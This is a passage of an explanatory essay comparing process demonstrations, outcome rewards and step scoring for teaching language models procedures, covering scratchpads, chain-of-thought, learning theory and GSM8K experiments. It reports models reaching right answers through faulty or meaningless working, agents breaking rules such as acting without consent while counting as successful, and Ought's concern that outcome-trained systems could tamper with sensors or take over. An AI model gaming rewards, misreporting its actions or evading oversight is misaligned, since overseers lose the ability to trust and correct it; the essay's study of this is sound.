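# Teaching language models a reasoning procedure by showing the steps

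## What it means to show a model the steps, and how that differs from scoring its answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the numbers inside the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting model writes fluently but isn't much use for any particular job. For example, if it is given a customer's letter asking for a refund, it may well continue the letter instead of answering it.

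Making a pretrained model useful takes two broad kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of the job done well, and the model continues to train on next-token prediction using those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually do both, in that order, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

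Demonstrations, which give a model examples to imitate, and feedback, which scores its output, can each cover the answer alone or the working as well. The written intermediate steps before an answer are called a reasoning trace. An answer demonstration shows only the answer, while a process demonstration also shows the trace. Outcome feedback depends only on the final answer, while process feedback scores each step. A developer who writes out the steps will want to know whether they improve the model's performance and whether the model follows them.

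### A refund request

Suppose a shop decides refunds in four steps. The clerk checks whether the customer asked within 30 days of delivery, then whether the item is unused, then whether an exception applies, and then decides. The only exception is that a faulty item can be refunded for a year, used or not.

A customer writes on 14 June. Her kettle arrived on 2 May, she has used it most mornings, and it has started to leak. Forty-three days have passed, so the request is late. The kettle is used, so it also fails the condition requirement. But it is faulty and less than a year old, so the exception applies and she gets her refund.

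| Training signal | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Answer demonstration | The letter, followed by "Refund." |
| Process demonstration | The letter, followed by "Delivered 2 May, requested 14 June: 43 days, too late. Used: fails on condition. Faulty within a year: exception applies. Refund." |
| Outcome feedback | The letter. The model writes an attempt and gets 1 if it ends in a refund, 0 if it does not. |
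| Process feedback | The letter. The model writes an attempt and gets a separate score for the date, the condition, the exceptions and the decision. |

Left to write its own attempt, the model might produce this: "Delivered 2 May, requested 14 June: 12 days, in time. Condition good. No exception needed. Refund." The decision is right, but the working is wrong from the first line. Outcome feedback gives the attempt full marks, while process feedback marks down at least the date calculation. The error does harm when the next customer asks for a refund after 43 days on a kettle that works, because the same bad arithmetic gets him a refund he should not have.

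*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports a trace error rate, which is the share of problems with a correct final answer whose working contains at least one wrong step. The paper measures these errors separately because a simple check of the final answer catches wrong answers but misses bad working that ends in a right one.

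How often a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning depends on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 50 correct answers to school mathematics problems, only two were reached by coincidence. A faulty calculation seldom produces the right integer, but a faulty procedure for deciding whether to grant a refund will often produce the right decision, because there are only two possible outcomes.

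Tests of models that carry out office procedures give much higher figures. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) ran 14 models through 47 simulated cases in which the model helps a patient get care. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission such as the patient's consent. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked at simulated customer service, including refunds, for a shop and an airline. They judged that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the setting. That range deserves more caution because another language model did most of the judging, whereas a fixed program checked each action in BABA-Bench. Both studies tested finished models without training them, but a developer who used the same outcome checks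 as a training score would have rewarded the runs that broke rules as well as those that followed them.

### The objectives

Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the answer, and let p stand for the probability that the model assigns. Training on answer demonstrations minimises

−log p(y | x).

This quantity, the loss, is zero when the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1, about 0.7 at a probability of one half and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. Training on process demonstrations minimises

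−log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z).

The first term is for producing the trace given the letter, the second for producing the answer given the letter and the trace. Since a model writes one token at a time, the sum splits further. If w₁, w₂, … w_T are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

with one term for each token. Developers normally leave the tokens of the question out of the sum, Lambert notes, so that the model learns to write replies and not customers' letters.

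Under this formula, an answer demonstration for the kettle corrects the model on a token or two, while a process demonstration corrects it on several dozen. The model also no longer has to get from the letter to "Refund" in one step, because the words "exception applies" now come before the decision. But the formula gives every token the same weight, so the crucial "43" counts for no more than a full stop. And during training each token follows the demonstrator's correct text, while in use it follows what the model has just written, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

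In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) fine-tuned a small model on 200 worked examples of finding a remainder by long division, and it then got over 80% of test problems right. Earlier researchers had reached just under 40% with two million question-and-answer pairs, but their model was even smaller, which may explain part of the difference. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) makes a closer comparison, on a task more like the refund desk's, in which the model reads conflicting evidence and must either answer or decline to. Two models trained with traces did better than the same models trained on answers alone, on nearly the same examples. When they declined, they were right to do so 19 to 20 percentage points more often. The trace-trained versions had 3–6% more examples, which seems too few to explain the gap.

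With feedback there is no text to copy. Outcome feedback maximises the expected score of the model's own attempts,

E[r(y)], where the model draws z and y from p(z, y | x),

and r(y) is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For process feedback, *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) replaces r(y) with a sum of scores, one for each step given the steps before it. In practice developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, so that the pursuit of a high score does not wreck everything else the model can do.

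These objectives look quite unlike imitation, but the update they produce is a close relative. To raise the expected score, training follows the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement)

E[r(y) ∇log p(z, y | x)].

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this is the gradient of ordinary next-token training, with each response weighted by its reward. It differs from training on a process demonstration because the model wrote the text itself and a score determines how strongly each response affects the update.

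The formula also shows how outcome feedback can reinforce faulty reasoning. The score r(y) depends only on the answer, but it multiplies the probability of the whole attempt, including the trace. If the model makes eight attempts at the kettle case and five end in a refund, two of them through the twelve-day mistake, all five get the same score. Training then makes the mistake more likely along with the decision, at least until the mistake leads to a wrong answer in other cases. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls such false positives the main weakness of checking final answers.

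If a five-step solution goes wrong at step three, a single score for the whole solution does not show which step was wrong. This difficulty is known as credit assignment. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares process feedback to a teacher pointing at the faulty line. If none of the eight attempts succeeds, every weight is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. Learning from a demonstration does not require the model to first succeed by chance, which is one reason to begin with imitation.

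*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that scoring individual steps can make training less stable and encourage long, padded traces unless the developer adds some overall constraint.

### What people have to supply

To write a process demonstration, someone must be able to do the task and be willing to spell out the steps, but they don't need to know anything about machine learning. Recchia emphasizes that anyone who can do long division can show how, and that if the model goes wrong, they can improve the examples without touching the training code. The drawback is the amount of work. Wei and colleagues describe large sets of good written reasoning as costly, and far more complicated to produce than simple question-and-answer pairs. An answer demonstration also requires someone who can do the task, but they don't have to explain their reasoning.

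Outcome feedback only requires a person or program to recognise a good result, which is usually much easier than writing one. Lambert describes this as a core intuition of the field that holds for both people and models. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it. A shop could check refund decisions in much the same way, using a file of approved past decisions.

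Process feedback needs a judge for each step, and the judge has to understand the task about as well as a demonstrator does. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that was wrong or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and steps after it as incorrect. Even for school arithmetic, they discarded about a fifth of the labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

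Developers therefore look for cheaper ways to score answers. One is a reward model, a second model trained to predict the score that a person or a check would give. Another is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, but its biases can affect what the trained model learns. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on such a grader's scores often drifted into informal thinking out loud. The researchers suspect that the grader mistook a self-questioning style for careful reasoning. They prefer a program that checks each intermediate claim against the facts, where such checks are possible. A program could count the days since 2 May, for example, but may not be able to tell whether a kettle is faulty.

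Uesato and colleagues class both imitating written solutions and scoring steps as "process-based" approaches. Both concern the steps, but only a demonstration shows the model a complete solution, and someone who can spot a wrong step cannot always write a correct one. Researchers have directly compared imitation and scoring on school mathematics.

### Judging which reply is better

Much chatbot training uses a weaker judgement than any of these. An annotator reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model r then learns to give the chosen reply the higher score. Researchers usually assume that a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model is trained to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and it then supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

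The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so no particular score means "correct". Lambert stresses that the chosen reply is often not a right answer, only better than the other. Suppose both replies refuse the kettle refund, one curtly and the other with an apology. The annotator rightly picks the apology, but neither reply mentions faulty goods or shows how to check for them, so the model learns to refuse valid claims more politely.

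Unlike imitation, comparison gives the model an example of what to avoid, the rejected reply. It also suits qualities like tone, which people recognise easily but struggle to specify. But it is an indirect way to teach a procedure with definite steps, because the model must happen to write a good trace before anyone can prefer it.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A developer can also show a model the steps without training it, by putting worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Earlier researchers had trained models to write out intermediate steps, in what one group called a scratchpad. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a handful of examples in the prompt could bring out similar behaviour in a large enough model. They wrote eight short problems with the reasoning included, placed them before the real question, and called the method chain-of-thought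 prompting. It did much to make reasoning traces popular. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, it raised one OpenAI model's score from 15.6% to 46.9%, according to figures collected in *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023).

Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked. To see whether the model merely benefited from having more tokens to compute with, they had it write a row of dots before answering, and it did about as well as with no reasoning. To see whether the examples merely helped it recall relevant facts, they moved the reasoning after the answer, and it did no better. The steps apparently had to be written in words before the answer. The method also needed a large model, since those below roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

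An example in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect ends when the example is removed. Mialon and colleagues list further drawbacks: long prompts take a lot of compute to run, only so many examples fit, and someone must find a prompt that works for each new task. Training shifts the work to the start. The model can learn from thousands of demonstrations and afterwards needs none of them in its prompt. Small models can benefit too, as Recchia's did. Current reasoning models write a long trace before answering, without being prompted to, because their training included it.

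Instructions in the prompt can help a great deal with a single case. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each patient's case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The models could follow a procedure well but had trouble finding it themselves. A shop with one fixed refund policy could paste it into the prompt. Training makes more sense when nobody can write out the route for each new case in advance.

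### Three meanings of consistency

People who want a model to follow a procedure often say they want consistency, and the word covers three separate things.

Training examples are uniform when they check the date before the condition every time and write the number of days in the same way. Recchia generated his with a script, which guarantees this. Even small differences can matter. Lambert describes two popular mathematics datasets that mark the final answer differently, one with a box and the other with a set phrase, and reports that training on both can produce a worse model than training on one. Prompting seems less sensitive to such differences. Wei and colleagues had three people write the reasoning for their examples, each in their own style, and every version beat the plain prompt by a wide margin.

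It can also describe behaviour across runs. Because a program usually picks tokens partly at random, it can check a letter carefully in one run and skip a step on the same letter in another. An average success rate doesn't show this variation. In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both reached every outcome and kept every rule in 52.5% of runs, but they did so in all three runs for only 27.7% and 38.3% of cases, respectively. With 47 cases, the gap between the models may be partly noise, but both figures are well below 52.5%. Even this measure doesn't require the same procedure every time, since two successful runs may take different permitted routes.

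The last meaning concerns whether a single reply's trace matches its answer. A reply fails this test if its trace ends "no exception applies, request too late" and its answer is "Refund". Cao and colleagues apply a related test to models that act as well as write, comparing what the model told the customer it had done with the record of its actions. A stricter test is whether the answer depended on the trace, or whether the model would have reached it anyway. Wei and colleagues' experiment with the order of reasoning and answer suggests some dependence on average, but it cannot show whether a particular answer depended on its trace, and they leave open what computation produces an answer.

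A model can meet all three criteria and still be wrong. In the kettle example, the twelve-day attempt finds that the return was in time and the kettle was in good condition, and its answer, a refund, follows from those steps. If every demonstration made the same mistake in counting days, the model might well repeat it on every run.

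## Long addition written out digit by digit

Long addition is about the simplest procedure a developer could demonstrate. Each step is either right or wrong, and a short program can write as many correct examples as needed. It was still hard for language models a few years ago. GPT-3, among the largest models of 2020, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits when it had only a few examples in its prompt. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out the working before the answer, in a "scratchpad". Their models were far weaker than today's, so the scores matter less now than the comparison between training with and without the working.

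### The working for 29 + 57

The question is "2 9 + 5 7", with spaces so that each digit is a separate token. The answer demonstration continues with "8 6", and the process demonstration with the lines below, where C stands for the carry.

| Text in the example | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The sum is copied out. The carry starts at 0. |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes after the comma and 1 is the carry. |
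| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so 8 goes in front of the 6 and the carry is 0. |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry goes in front of the digits. |
| 8 6 | The answer, without the leading zero. |

Written steps help partly because they give the model more computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, it has only one pass through those layers to compute the first digit, however long the numbers are. The first digit is also the hardest, because the model writes from left to right but carries move from right to left. In 49,999 + 50,001, for example, the leading 1 depends on a carry from the last column. A scratchpad, where the model writes its working before the answer, provides another pass through the layers for every token of working and lets the model start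 from the right.

The text also serves as a memory, because once the model has written "C: 1", it can look back at the carry instead of holding it in its internal activity. Writing the carry down forces the model to choose a definite value, 0 or 1, and Nye and colleagues expected this to stop small internal errors from building up over many steps. Developers can also read the working, see where it tends to go wrong and revise the format.

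### Addition, polynomials and programs

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They trained a second set of models on the same kind of sums but gave only the answers. They tested the models on 10,000 new sums of the same lengths, plus 1,000 with nine-digit numbers and 1,000 with ten-digit numbers.

Models with a scratchpad learned to add once they were above a certain size, while models trained to give only the answer failed even at 1 billion parameters. On the longer numbers, the answer-only models failed completely, and the scratchpad models improved with size.

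The scratchpad apparently helped because the model wrote out the steps when answering, not because scratchpad examples contain more text to learn from. When the researchers took models trained with the scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly, these did no better than models that had never seen the working. In Wei and colleagues' test, writing rows of dots instead of steps did not help, which suggests that the extra tokens need to hold the intermediate results.

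The scratchpad helped less with polynomials. The model had to evaluate a polynomial such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and the scratchpad listed the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total. After fine-tuning on 10,000 polynomials, a model with 8 billion parameters got 50.7% right with the scratchpad and 31.8% without it. A model with 137 billion parameters, given four examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, got 20.1% right with the scratchpad and 8.8% without it.

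The scratchpad did worse than answering directly in one experiment, where the model had to predict the output of a short Python program written by a person. The scratchpad listed each line as the program ran it, with the value of every variable afterwards. Trained on only 374 programming tasks, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% of the test tasks and the answer-only model solved 10.3%. A task counted as solved only if the model was right on all three of its test inputs. The scratchpad model was slightly ahead on individual inputs, at 24.6% to 22.0%, which makes the result less clear.

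The researchers then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them and recorded what happened at each line. With these added to the training data, the scratchpad model solved 17.3% of tasks, while the answer-only model fell to 5.1%. Adding two more sources of programs raised the scratchpad model's score to 26.6%.

The same experiment shows how often the model reached the right output through a faulty trace. A trace counted as exact only if every line and every variable matched the real run.

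| Training data for the scratchpad model | Right output | Exact trace | Share of right outputs with a trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 tasks | 24.6% | 6.7% | 73% |
| With 17,000 programs added | 35.5% | 26.8% | 25% |
| With two further sources | 46.0% | 41.9% | 9% |

With little data, the model could imitate the format of a trace but not carry out the steps, and most of its correct outputs did not come from correct working. It nearly always followed the steps when it got the output right once it had plenty of data. Output accuracy not quite doubled while exact traces rose sixfold, an increase that a developer who checked only the outputs would have missed.

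### Spelling out the carry rule

An example can show every step and still leave the rule unclear. In 182 + 376, the first column from the right gives 2 + 6 = 8 with no carry, the second gives 8 + 7 = 15 with a carry of 1, and the third gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 with no carry. Anyone who knows addition sees that a column carries when its sum is more than 9, but the example also fits the rule that the second column always carries, or that a column carries when one digit is odd and the other even.

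In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent such misreadings. Their method, algorithmic prompting, spells out each step in words and equations, including the calculation that produces the carry. It also copies the remaining digits into every step, so the model always takes the last digit and never has to count to the right position. They used only prompts, with no training, on Codex, an OpenAI model built for programming.

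Given three worked examples with answers of up to five digits, the model got 90.5% of sums right when the answer had 19 digits, compared with 9.5% when the prompt contained only questions and answers. The method also improved accuracy on subtraction (65.6% against 16.7%), multiplication (79.7% against 5.5%) and deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (95% against 50%, which is chance).

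Nye and colleagues' original scratchpad format worked well in training but did extremely badly as a prompt. The likely reason is that the three examples in the prompt left open many wrong rules for carrying digits, nearly all of which the 100,000 training examples had ruled out. A developer with few examples therefore has more reason to explain the rule in each one.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the model was following the algorithm it had been given. They first checked the sums it got right and found that every intermediate step was also right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wrong digit or carry nearly always makes the final answer wrong.

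Their other test is more convincing. They planted mistakes in the prompt's worked examples by changing one of the digits in the calculation. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of steps had a mistake, and to almost zero when every step did. If the model had used the examples only for their layout and done the sums as it learned to in pretraining, it would have kept getting them right, but it copied the faulty method. A trained model has no examples in its prompt to alter, so researchers who want to run the same test on one have to corrupt its training traces.

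Following a rigid procedure can make a model worse at other parts of a task. Zhou and colleagues tried the addition method on 50 school word problems with large numbers. One copy of the model set up each problem and passed the sums to a second copy that had the addition prompt. Accuracy on the sums rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, and overall accuracy doubled to 55.8%. But the share of problems that the model set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because the special notation for handing over a sum interfered with its ordinary reasoning.

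### Longer numbers than the examples showed

People who learn long addition on three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit numbers, because the rule for a column never changes. Each column has only 200 possible cases, because the top digit and the bottom digit can each take ten values and the carry is 0 or 1. A model that learned all 200, and how to move from one column to the next, could in principle add numbers of any length. Researchers call this ability length generalisation, and they often use it to test whether a model has learned the procedure or a method that works only on the lengths it saw in training.

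Even a nearly perfect model loses accuracy as the numbers grow. A model that gets each column right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets 92% of eight-digit sums right but only 37% of hundred-digit ones. By the same arithmetic, 90.5% accuracy at 19 digits corresponds to about 99.5% per column. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, however, most mistakes came in the early steps, when many digits were still left to add, and few came at the end, where the model had gone furthest beyond its examples.

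In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) study when a learned step keeps working beyond the number of steps shown. They replace addition with a task they can analyse exactly. A small attention model gets L data points and has to estimate D unknown numbers (the weights in a linear regression). Each demonstration starts from an estimate of zero and shows K steps of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the estimate to fit the data better. The model learns to predict the next estimate from the current one, then runs on its own for more than K steps.

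With M training tasks, the model learns the exact update rule, and so continues correctly past the end of the demonstrations, when

M(K − 1)/D > max(1, D/L).

The count is K − 1 because the first step always starts from zero, so it doesn't show how to improve an existing estimate. For D = 96 and two-step demonstrations, the model needs more than 96 tasks if each has 192 data points, and at least 154 if each has only 60. Three-step demonstrations would halve both figures. The formula is exact only for very large problems, but simulations at D = 96 agreed with its predictions.

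Below the threshold, long runs can fail in two ways. If each step adds a small error that later steps never correct, the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. It grows exponentially if each step instead magnifies the errors already there. Takanami and Pehlevan also found that when each task has few data points, adding demonstrations can make long runs worse before it makes them better. A developer who gives up because a modest batch made results on longer problems worse might therefore be stopping too soon. The same patterns appeared in somewhat more complex attention models, but these all did regression, and language models may fail in other ways.

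### How many examples the model needs

Written steps also affect how many examples a learner needs, and here there are now fairly complete mathematical answers. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, set out the model that later papers use. A next-token generator is a function f that takes any string of tokens and returns the next one. Starting from a question x, it produces

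z₁ = f(x), z₂ = f(x, z₁), … z_T = f(x, z₁ … z_T₋₁).

The last token, z_T, is the answer, and the tokens before it are the trace. The function f is the same at every step, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token.

The learner has a class of candidate generators, one of which produced all the examples. It sees either questions with answers or questions with whole traces. In both cases, it must predict the answers to new questions with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of examples. The difficulty depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. A class with a higher VC dimension can fit more patterns, so the learner needs more examples to identify a suitable candidate.

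Joshi and colleagues proved that with answers alone, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to T × d, and that for some classes no method can avoid this. With traces, it grows at most in proportion to d × log T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then removed the logarithm. For any class with finite VC dimension, there is a constant c such that

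(c/ε)(log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

examples with traces are enough, whatever the value of T. With answers alone, they showed that almost any rate of growth between none and linear occurs for some class. So long procedures do not always need more answer demonstrations, but they can.

A version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a hidden string is T zeros followed by T coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. Each question gives the first k zeros, with k chosen at random from 1 to T, and the learner must write the next T symbols. The answer is the last of these, the k-th coin flip.

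Let T be 3 and the string 000101. The question "00" continues 0, 1, 0. The answer alone reveals the second flip, while the trace reveals the first as well. The question "000" continues 1, 0, 1, so a single trace reveals all three flips. If the learner guesses whenever it has not seen the flip it needs, these are the numbers of random examples that bring its average error down to 10%:

| Steps T | Examples with answers alone | Examples with traces |
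|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 | 161 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,609 | 4 |

Each answer determines one flip, and the number of flips grows with T. A trace from a question with k zeros determines the first k flips, so four random traces cover about 80% of them at any length. More generally, a trace of T steps contains T worked examples of the same next-token rule, so a longer procedure provides more examples.

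### What the theorem assumes

The result by Hanneke and colleagues requires a single expert who follows one rule without error. A script that generates sums meets this condition, but a team of people writing out their reasoning does not. The result also assumes a finite vocabulary and one correct answer that is a single token long, whereas a mathematical theorem may have many valid proofs. The constant c can also be large, because in their proof it depends on d multiplied by a second quantity that may be exponentially larger than d. For a network with billions of parameters, the guarantee could therefore require more examples than anyone has.

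The training and test questions come from the same source and T is the same for both, so the theorem does not cover length generalisation. A learner may need no more examples for hundred-step problems than for ten-step ones, provided the examples are themselves hundred-step problems. Takanami and Pehlevan study the separate question of whether ten-step examples would prepare a learner for hundred-step problems.

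Ordinary training also produces one model, whereas the proof uses a majority vote among several. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) explains that a single generator that fits every training trace can still need a number of examples that grows with log T, because one mistake anywhere makes the whole trace wrong. If several generators train on different random samples of the traces and vote on each token, then when one makes a mistake, most of the others are usually right. About 16 voters suffice for 1,000 steps and 26 for a million, at 95% confidence. With a two-symbol vocabulary, this method needs the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor. The developer can then distil the voters into one generator, which takes more questions but not their answers.

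All of these results are about the number of examples needed, but traces may have an even larger advantage in computing time. Joshi and colleagues consider generators that give each of the last d bits a weight and output 1 if the total is high enough. About d² answers contain enough information to learn such a generator, however many steps there are, but no reasonably fast method can extract it, assuming that certain standard problems in cryptography are hard. With traces, finding the weights is a routine calculation. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* reports a similar gap for a one-layer transformer. The transformer learned all the steps at once by imitation when it was given the correct earlier steps during training, whereas reinforcement learning with rewards for final answers alone could be hard.

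This speed depends on the traces all following the same procedure. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, consider two experts who always reach the same correct answer by different steps, as if one added from the right and the other from the left. Under similar cryptographic assumptions, learning from a mixture of their traces can be too slow to be practical, even when learning from either expert alone is easy, so a small set of traces from one expert can be more useful than a large unsorted set from both.

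### How much a trace reveals

Some traces teach much more than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the difference by asking how easily a trace exposes a wrong procedure. For the correct procedure h* and a rival h, they define

I(h*, h) = −log P(h* and h give the same trace and the same answer),

where P is the probability over random questions. The value for a whole class, I(ε), is the lowest value among all rivals that answer wrongly more than a fraction ε of the time. For a finite class of N procedures, the number of examples needed is at most

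(log N + log 1/δ) / I(ε).

With answers alone, ε replaces I(ε). Since I(ε) is at least ε, correct traces from a procedure within the class cannot increase the number of examples needed.

Suppose a clerk at the refund desk has a faulty way of counting days that gives the wrong number for half of all letters but changes the decision for only one in a hundred. The chance that the fault has stayed hidden falls below one in a thousand after 688 letters with decisions alone, but after only ten with traces.

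A trace unrelated to how the answer is produced doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, while a trace that states the whole procedure reduces it to one. Altabaa and colleagues simulated cases between these extremes, using simple machines that move from state to state as they read a string of ten symbols. The measure predicted that traces would cut the number of examples by a factor of about 600, and the observed factor was between 100 and 1,000. For a small class of the weighted-bit generators, the predicted factor was six and the observed factor was about five. Showing only the beginning of each trace kept most of the benefit, since the later steps mostly repeated information from the earlier ones.

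Traces can do harm when no candidate in the class can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class in which one candidate gets every answer right but none ever produces the demonstrated steps. All the candidates then score equally badly on the traces, so the learner has no basis for choosing the one that gets the answers right. The learner would do better to ignore the traces and train on the answers alone.

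## School mathematics: imitating human solutions or rewarding right answers

In April 2022 Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should supervise reasoning that people understand instead of rewarding good results. Its essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* by Stuhlmüller and Byun, places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems break a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. Outcome-based systems are trained as a whole to produce final results that score well.

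People already trust a lot of work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted the same kind of confidence in AI. Under its proposal, a developer would divide a long task into short ones and collect human demonstrations and feedback for each, using both imitation and scoring.

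Ought gave two main reasons for judging a system's reasoning rather than its outcomes. First, many important tasks have no outcome to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast, for example, but a person can judge the reasoning behind it today. Second, developers can't write down everything people want, so any score only approximates it, and a capable enough system will raise the score in whatever way is easiest, perhaps by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought feared that this could end with AI systems taking over. It also thought that training on outcomes would be hard to reverse, because once training has optimised a whole system for results, its parts no longer have separate roles that a person could check.

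In comments on the essay, one reader doubted that process-based systems stay easy to understand as they grow. This reader expected to predict a system's failures better from knowing what it was optimised for than from reading thousands of lines of human-written code, and suggested using limited human effort to specify outcomes better. Another pointed out that people would need a good procedure for every task, and that a fixed procedure could limit what a model comes up with. A third expected strong commercial pressure to optimise for results anyway.

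Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, objected that the case for process-based supervision mixes up a plan and a hope. The plan is to have an AI print its steps and to reward those that look good, in the hope that the AI is doing nothing beyond the printed steps. But the AI does a lot of unseen computation before it prints anything, and that computation could serve some other aim.

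Most of Byrnes's article concerns a variant by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which people judge each proposed action before it has any effect and training ignores what happens afterwards. Byrnes agrees that training would then not reinforce a grab for money or influence just because it succeeded. But he expects the method to make very advanced AI much less capable. His example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played for reasons that no human could follow at the time. A supervisor who rewards only moves that make sense to people would never get a move like that.

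Much of this dispute is about systems far more powerful than those of 2022. Experiments on school mathematics can settle a smaller part of it, namely whether rewarding right answers leads to worse reasoning than imitating people, and whether imitation reduces accuracy.

### One model, two kinds of training

Later in 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared imitating human solutions with rewarding right answers. They used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with solutions written by people, training on 7,118 problems and testing on another 1,319. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it.

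The researchers started both conditions from a language model with 70 billion parameters. For the imitation condition, they fine-tuned it on the human solutions for a little more than two passes through the training set. For the outcome condition, they prompted the model with five worked examples and had it generate 96 solutions to each problem. They fine-tuned it on the solutions that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process for up to five rounds. Apart from the five examples, its training included no human solutions. The outcome condition required people to supply between one and four tokens per problem, compared with hundreds for imitation.

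At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The program took the most common answer as final and randomly picked one of the solutions that reached it. To measure each model's trace error rate, annotators then read 200 of its solutions that had correct answers.

| Training | Wrong answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the five-example prompt | 41.5% | not measured |
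| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Rewarding right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation, then rewarding right answers | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |

The model trained to imitate human solutions and the model rewarded for right answers were about equally accurate, but the second made nearly twice as many trace errors. Out of 1,000 problems, the error rates imply that the first model would give about 90 correct answers with faulty working and the second about 150.

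One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on right answers correctly found six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues picked this example because it is bad, but it shows that the reward allowed meaningless explanations as long as the calculation worked.

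Outcome feedback had an advantage that did not show up with voting. When each model wrote a single solution, always choosing the most likely next token, the model trained to imitate human solutions got 41.1% of problems wrong and the model trained on right answers got 36.4% wrong. On unfamiliar pre-algebra problems from a harder dataset, the two methods did about equally well, and all the models tested got between 63% and 68% wrong.

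### How well people can spot a wrong step

The ranges in the table are wide because two annotators read each solution and often disagreed. The low end counts solutions in which both found a mistake, and the high end counts those in which either did. They disagreed on 24% of solutions from the model trained on right answers and 13% of those from the imitating model, which gives the width of each range. The model trained on right answers did worse at both ends, but the ranges overlap, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

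Overall, the annotators agreed on 87% of these solutions. That sounds high, but most of the solutions were sound, so two people who ticked "correct" most of the time would agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

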